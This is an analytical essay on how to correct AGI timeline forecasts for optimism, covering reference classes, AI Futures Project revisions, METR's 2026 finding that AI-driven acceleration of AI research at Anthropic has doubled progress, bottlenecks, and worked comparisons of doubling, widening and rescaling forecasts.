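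The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing *AI 2027*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. A large part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. The group then moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, beginning with its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

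| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. In November, Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

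No outcome has yet confirmed any of these revisions, but they fit poorly with a standard correction for optimism. If a group is reliably too optimistic, its dates should keep moving later. This group's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so a reader who responded to the first change by adding a few years would now be further from the group's own view.

Correcting every forecast by the same factor would also leave most of the disagreement in place. Doubling the wait moves the panel's date from 2050 to about 2074. Legg's forecast implies a median at most 13 months away, so doubling the wait moves it to early 2029 at the latest, and tripling it to early 2030. The corrected date depends far more on whose forecast is used than on whether the wait is doubled or tripled.

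### Too early, but by how much?

Project planners, makers of cultured meat, car executives and the founders of AI all gave dates that were too early. Forecasters of solar power and of recent AI benchmarks mostly underestimated the pace of progress. The first premise is therefore false as a general rule about technology, but a weaker version of it is still defensible.

One argument for lengthening AI timelines is that studies comparing predicted dates with actual ones leave out inventions that still haven't arrived, so forecasts of new technology probably tend to be too early.

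That defence shows which way to adjust timelines but not by how much. The median road project in the British uplift data took 1.11 times as long as planned, while the computer chess victory Simon forecast took 4 times as long as he predicted. These ratios would extend a four-year forecast to 4.4 years and 16 years respectively. The choice between them depends on whether forecasting AGI is more like planning a road or guessing when a computer will win at chess.

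### Which class does AGI belong to?

A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and each class has a different death rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the reference-class problem. Combining all three descriptions gives a closer match but fewer cases, and with enough detail the class contains only that person.

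Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that a version of the reference class problem arises for all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. If Hájek is right, forecasters can't avoid the problem by relying on intuition, because they still have to treat some features of a case as relevant and ignore others. Hájek's response was to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The chance that a project finishes on time, given that it is a road project, can have a clear value even if no single number is *the* chance that it finishes on time.

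The table applies four classes to a forecast, made at the end of 2026, that AGI is four years away. The first two rows use Davidson's calendar-year formula with 70 failed years.

| Reference class | What the class records | Result for "four years" |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals | years of trying before success | 1% chance within four years |
| Transformative technologies | how rarely they appear | under 2% chance within four years |
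| Finished IT projects | actual time divided by planned time | P50 of 4.0 years, P80 of 6.3 |
| Recent forecasts about AI | actual time divided by forecast time | roughly 2 to 6 years |

Ambitious research goals resemble AGI in that nobody could list the remaining steps in advance, but a forecast based on them leaves out what AI systems can already do.

**Transformative technologies** are a stranger choice of reference class, because they are grouped by their effects. The steam engine changed the economy more than the zipper did, but we can't infer from that alone which was harder to invent. The class is more useful for judging claims about AGI's economic effects than for judging when someone will build it.

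Like an AI company's next model, an IT project has a budget, a staff and a target date. It also has a specification, and if it runs late, its sponsor can finish sooner by dropping features. But an AI company can't reach AGI sooner by dropping half the occupations from its definition of the term.

Recent forecasts about AI concern the same technology and often come from the same forecasters, but a few improvements in language models account for most of the results.

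A forecaster can combine reference classes, but the result then depends more on the weights than on the data, and no record of past cases can determine the weights. Suppose a forecaster gives weight *w* to the four-year median as it stands, which implies a 50% chance of AGI within four years, and the remaining weight to the 1% estimate from research goals. The combined chance is about 26% if *w* is a half and 11% if *w* is a fifth.

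The second premise is easier to defend if we compare the forecasters' errors instead of the technologies, as Kahneman and Tversky proposed for new products. People who forecast AGI often work on it or raise money for it, as the makers of cultured meat did for their product. This is a good reason to distrust a company's launch dates, but a poor reason to lengthen the forecasts of superforecasters, who have no product to sell and have recently underestimated AI progress.

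Past forecasts of AGI itself, used as the reference class, provide little information about how much longer AGI will take. Every forecast whose date has passed was wrong, but that would be true whether AGI arrives next year or in 2126.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

People often defend longer timelines by appealing to the outside view without naming a reference class. Kokotajlo objected to this in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). The term originally meant reference-class forecasting, but he had heard people use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, distrusting claims that sound weird, and correcting for bias. He roughly estimated that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The rest gave other methods credibility that came from evidence for reference-class forecasting.

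One of the essay's examples is a forecaster who feels that things take longer than people expect and so lengthens a timeline: "Eh, 2x longer seems good enough for now". Kokotajlo accepts that this correction may be valid but insists on calling it bias correction by intuition. The factor of two isn't based on data, and people who correct for one bias this way often don't ask whether another bias pushes in the opposite direction.

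One reviewer found the essay reasonable but its remedy far too strong. The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes giving those up, and would have asked people to say more precisely what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal sensible but stood by the original. Another reader thought the broad categories were still useful for distinguishing outside-view arguments, which are based on patterns, from inside-view arguments, which are based on mechanisms.

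Base rates can be useful despite the difficulty Hájek described in choosing a reference class. Questions in political forecasting tournaments also fit many reference classes, and entrants have no formal rule for choosing one, yet those who use base rates still tend to do better. Kokotajlo agreed, and had never opposed reference classes.

The tournaments only partly support using base rates to forecast AGI, though. Their questions usually resolve within months or a few years, so entrants learn which kinds of reference class work well. Nobody has had that feedback on AGI. Plausible reference classes for AGI also give unusually different estimates. One implies a 1% chance within four years, and another implies about 50%.

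Even a loose comparison with the past can expose a weak argument. Some people reasoned that AI reached insect-level intelligence just as computers matched an insect's brain, so human-level AI should follow soon after computers matched a human brain. A critic noted that Nick Bostrom had dated insect-level AI to the 1970s, while Hans Moravec, in a book from around 1990, had thought it recent. That able people formed the same impression of very different machines is a reason to give the impression little weight, but it doesn't show how many years to add to a forecast.

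### Twice the old pace

Past errors are a guide to new ones only if the process being forecast stays roughly the same. The main evidence that AI research has changed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on its models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The published measure of progress is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

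Doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of it, and computing stays on trend, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
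2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, its increase has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

This surprised forecasters who already expected AI to speed up research. Lifland and colleagues translate METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up.

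If the new pace lasts, it can outweigh a correction for optimism. Suppose AGI needs four more years of progress at the old rate. At twice that rate, it takes two years. If the rate also keeps doubling every year, it takes 15 months. A forecast that had doubled the four years to eight to correct for older errors would be far too late in both cases.

However, Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strongly it supports the conclusion.

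The timing may have another explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company may therefore have had one jump of about the same size from the same cause, with Anthropic's coming later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which gives this explanation some support. If this explanation is right, the faster pace is real, but we have less reason to expect it to keep increasing.

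Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing used for training. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

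labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to increase 5.3-fold if research computing stays on its old trend, but only 3-fold if research computing is at twice that trend. This matters to forecasters mainly because the two inputs have different limits. AI assistance may keep improving cheaply, while each doubling of research computing requires twice as many chips.

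Researchers' own reports don't settle how much AI helps. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated a 12-fold speed-up in their own work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that even with a 7-fold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only about 40% of the team's staff to keep current models, which implies a 1.3-fold speed-up. But this figure understates the total effect because it compares current models with an older one rather than with no AI. In a wider survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains.

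Exaggerated reports of how much AI speeds up coding affect the forecast date less than one might expect. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a simple model in which AI makes coding *u* times as fast and *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. With Kokotajlo's values, *u* is 2 today, the doubling time is five months, and the Automated Coder arrives when *u* reaches 20. That takes log₂(19/1), or 4.2, doublings, which puts the date at May 2028. If *u* is only 1.2 today, the date is a year later, in May 2029. If instead the doubling time is ten months, the date is 21 months later, in early 2030.

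### Bottlenecks and slow deployment

METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but a year is short compared with most AGI forecasts, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. An obstacle may also go unnoticed while other parts of the work still take most of the time. If AI speeds up tasks that take 80% of research time by a factor of ten and can't help with the rest, research becomes 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only five times as fast, because the other 20% would still take as long as before.

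Computing power for experiments is the most likely limit of this kind. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI would soon automate its own research, but only moderately more confident that an explosive feedback loop would follow. A doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the view that computing power was already a tight constraint, but it could still become one later, which Davidson had always found more plausible. Some software improvements may also work only on larger systems, so researchers would have to wait for the hardware however fast they think.

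Automating AI research might not lead quickly to AI that can do everything else. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines often expect the delay to come afterward, when progress depends on collecting data from other kinds of work. METR examined only AI research, much of it through tasks with clear answers, so its findings give these people little reason to change their minds. A program either runs or fails within minutes, but a hospital may need years to learn whether a new way of managing patients is better.

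Merge bias can add a further delay, because the expert panel's definition of AGI requires success in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. If there were 100 occupations, each with an independent 99% chance of meeting the standard by some year, the chance that all of them met it would be only 37%. The true figure would be higher, because a better model would help with many occupations at once, but a single lagging occupation would still delay the milestone.

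High costs can delay a commercial product after the first demonstration. Suppose a system can do all the required work in 2030 at 40 times the cost of human labour, and its cost halves each year. It would meet the panel's limit of five times the cost of human labour in 2033. Most panellists would also have to agree that the system qualifies, and people have disagreed for years about whether taxis that call remote staff for help count as driverless.

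Wide use can take even longer where it depends on permits, vehicles, buildings or legal responsibility. But deployment isn't always slow, as the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue shows.

Governments or companies might also slow development on purpose. Lifland and colleagues exclude such a slowdown from their dates, and they argue in favour of one. If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 35%. This adjustment makes the date later, but it isn't a correction for optimism, because the forecasters said they had left slowdowns out.

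Tadepalli also doubts that AI assistance now decides which company leads. Google DeepMind's newest models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its internal models were apparently weaker. Catching up should have been hard if better internal AI gave a company a growing advantage.

None of this requires the third premise, since each obstacle delays AGI for its own reason, however large past errors were. The premise can be defended separately, on the grounds that forecasters are habitually optimistic and faster research doesn't change that. *AI 2027* included acceleration in its scenario, and most of what it predicted still took longer than it said. This error might therefore persist even if progress keeps speeding up. However, the record is short, comes from one group, and changed noticeably within a year.

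### Three ways to correct "four years"

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of four years until AGI, with the lognormal spread used in earlier examples (σ = 1). The table compares doubling the forecast, widening it to σ = 1.5 around the same median, and rescaling it by the pace at which the predictions in *AI 2027* have come true.

| Forecast | Median (years) | P80 (years) | Chance within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 10 years |
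|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 9.3 | 24% | 50% | 82% |
| Doubled | 8.0 | 18.6 | 8% | 24% | 59% |
| Widened | 4.0 | 14.1 | 32% | 50% | 73% |
| Rescaled, 75% pace | 5.3 | 12.4 | 16% | 39% | 74% |
| Rescaled, 65% pace | 6.2 | 14.3 | 13% | 33% | 69% |

Doubling a timeline makes sense only if similar milestones typically took twice as long as predicted and the forecaster has not already allowed for this. The founders of AI would have needed to at least double theirs. Excluding driverless cars, the recent AI forecasts that avoid the early-resolution trap have ratios of actual to predicted time between about 0.5 and 1.5, so the record does not support doubling for most current forecasters. Doubling is also not a cautious choice for someone who has to prepare for an early arrival, because it cuts the estimated chance of AGI within two years by two thirds.

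Widening a forecast assumes that the forecaster is too confident but no more likely to predict too early than too late. It raises the chance of AGI within two years as well as the chance of waiting more than ten, so people who call for "humility" about timelines may be asking for a higher chance of early arrival. The median wait does not change, but the mean rises from 6.6 years to 12.3. A forecaster's past ranges can show how much widening is needed. If the forecaster's 80% ranges contained only half of the outcomes, σ should be 1.9 times as large. Some forecasts are already wide. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a median date of January 2030 but a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

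Rescaling assumes that future milestones will slip in the same proportion as those already measured. It uses the most relevant data of the three methods, but the data must concern the same kind of forecast as the one being corrected. *AI 2027* described a most likely course of events (a mode), not a median. The end of 2027 is 2.7 years after its publication in April 2025. At 75% of the predicted pace, those 2.7 years become 3.6, which moves the end date to late 2028. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, so the slower pace supports his median, and multiplying it by 1.33 because the mode was too early would be a mistake.

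The result also depends on which measure one uses and what changes one expects. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario would end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that date to mid-2030 because they expected computing and staff to grow more slowly than before. AI's speed-up of research, however, seems to have reached in 19 months the level it reached after 24 in the scenario. Rescaling by that measure alone would shorten four years to 3.2.

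If progress is twice as fast and stays so, the 5.3 years become 2.7 for a forecaster who assumed the old pace of research. A forecaster who has read METR's findings has already included the speed-up, so halving the wait again would count it twice.

A reader who adds a few years to a forecast that has already been corrected for optimism is correcting it twice. The AI Futures Project already uses the 65% pace as one reason for expecting an Automated Coder in 2028. Lifland also moved an earlier model's date for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown flaws in the model.
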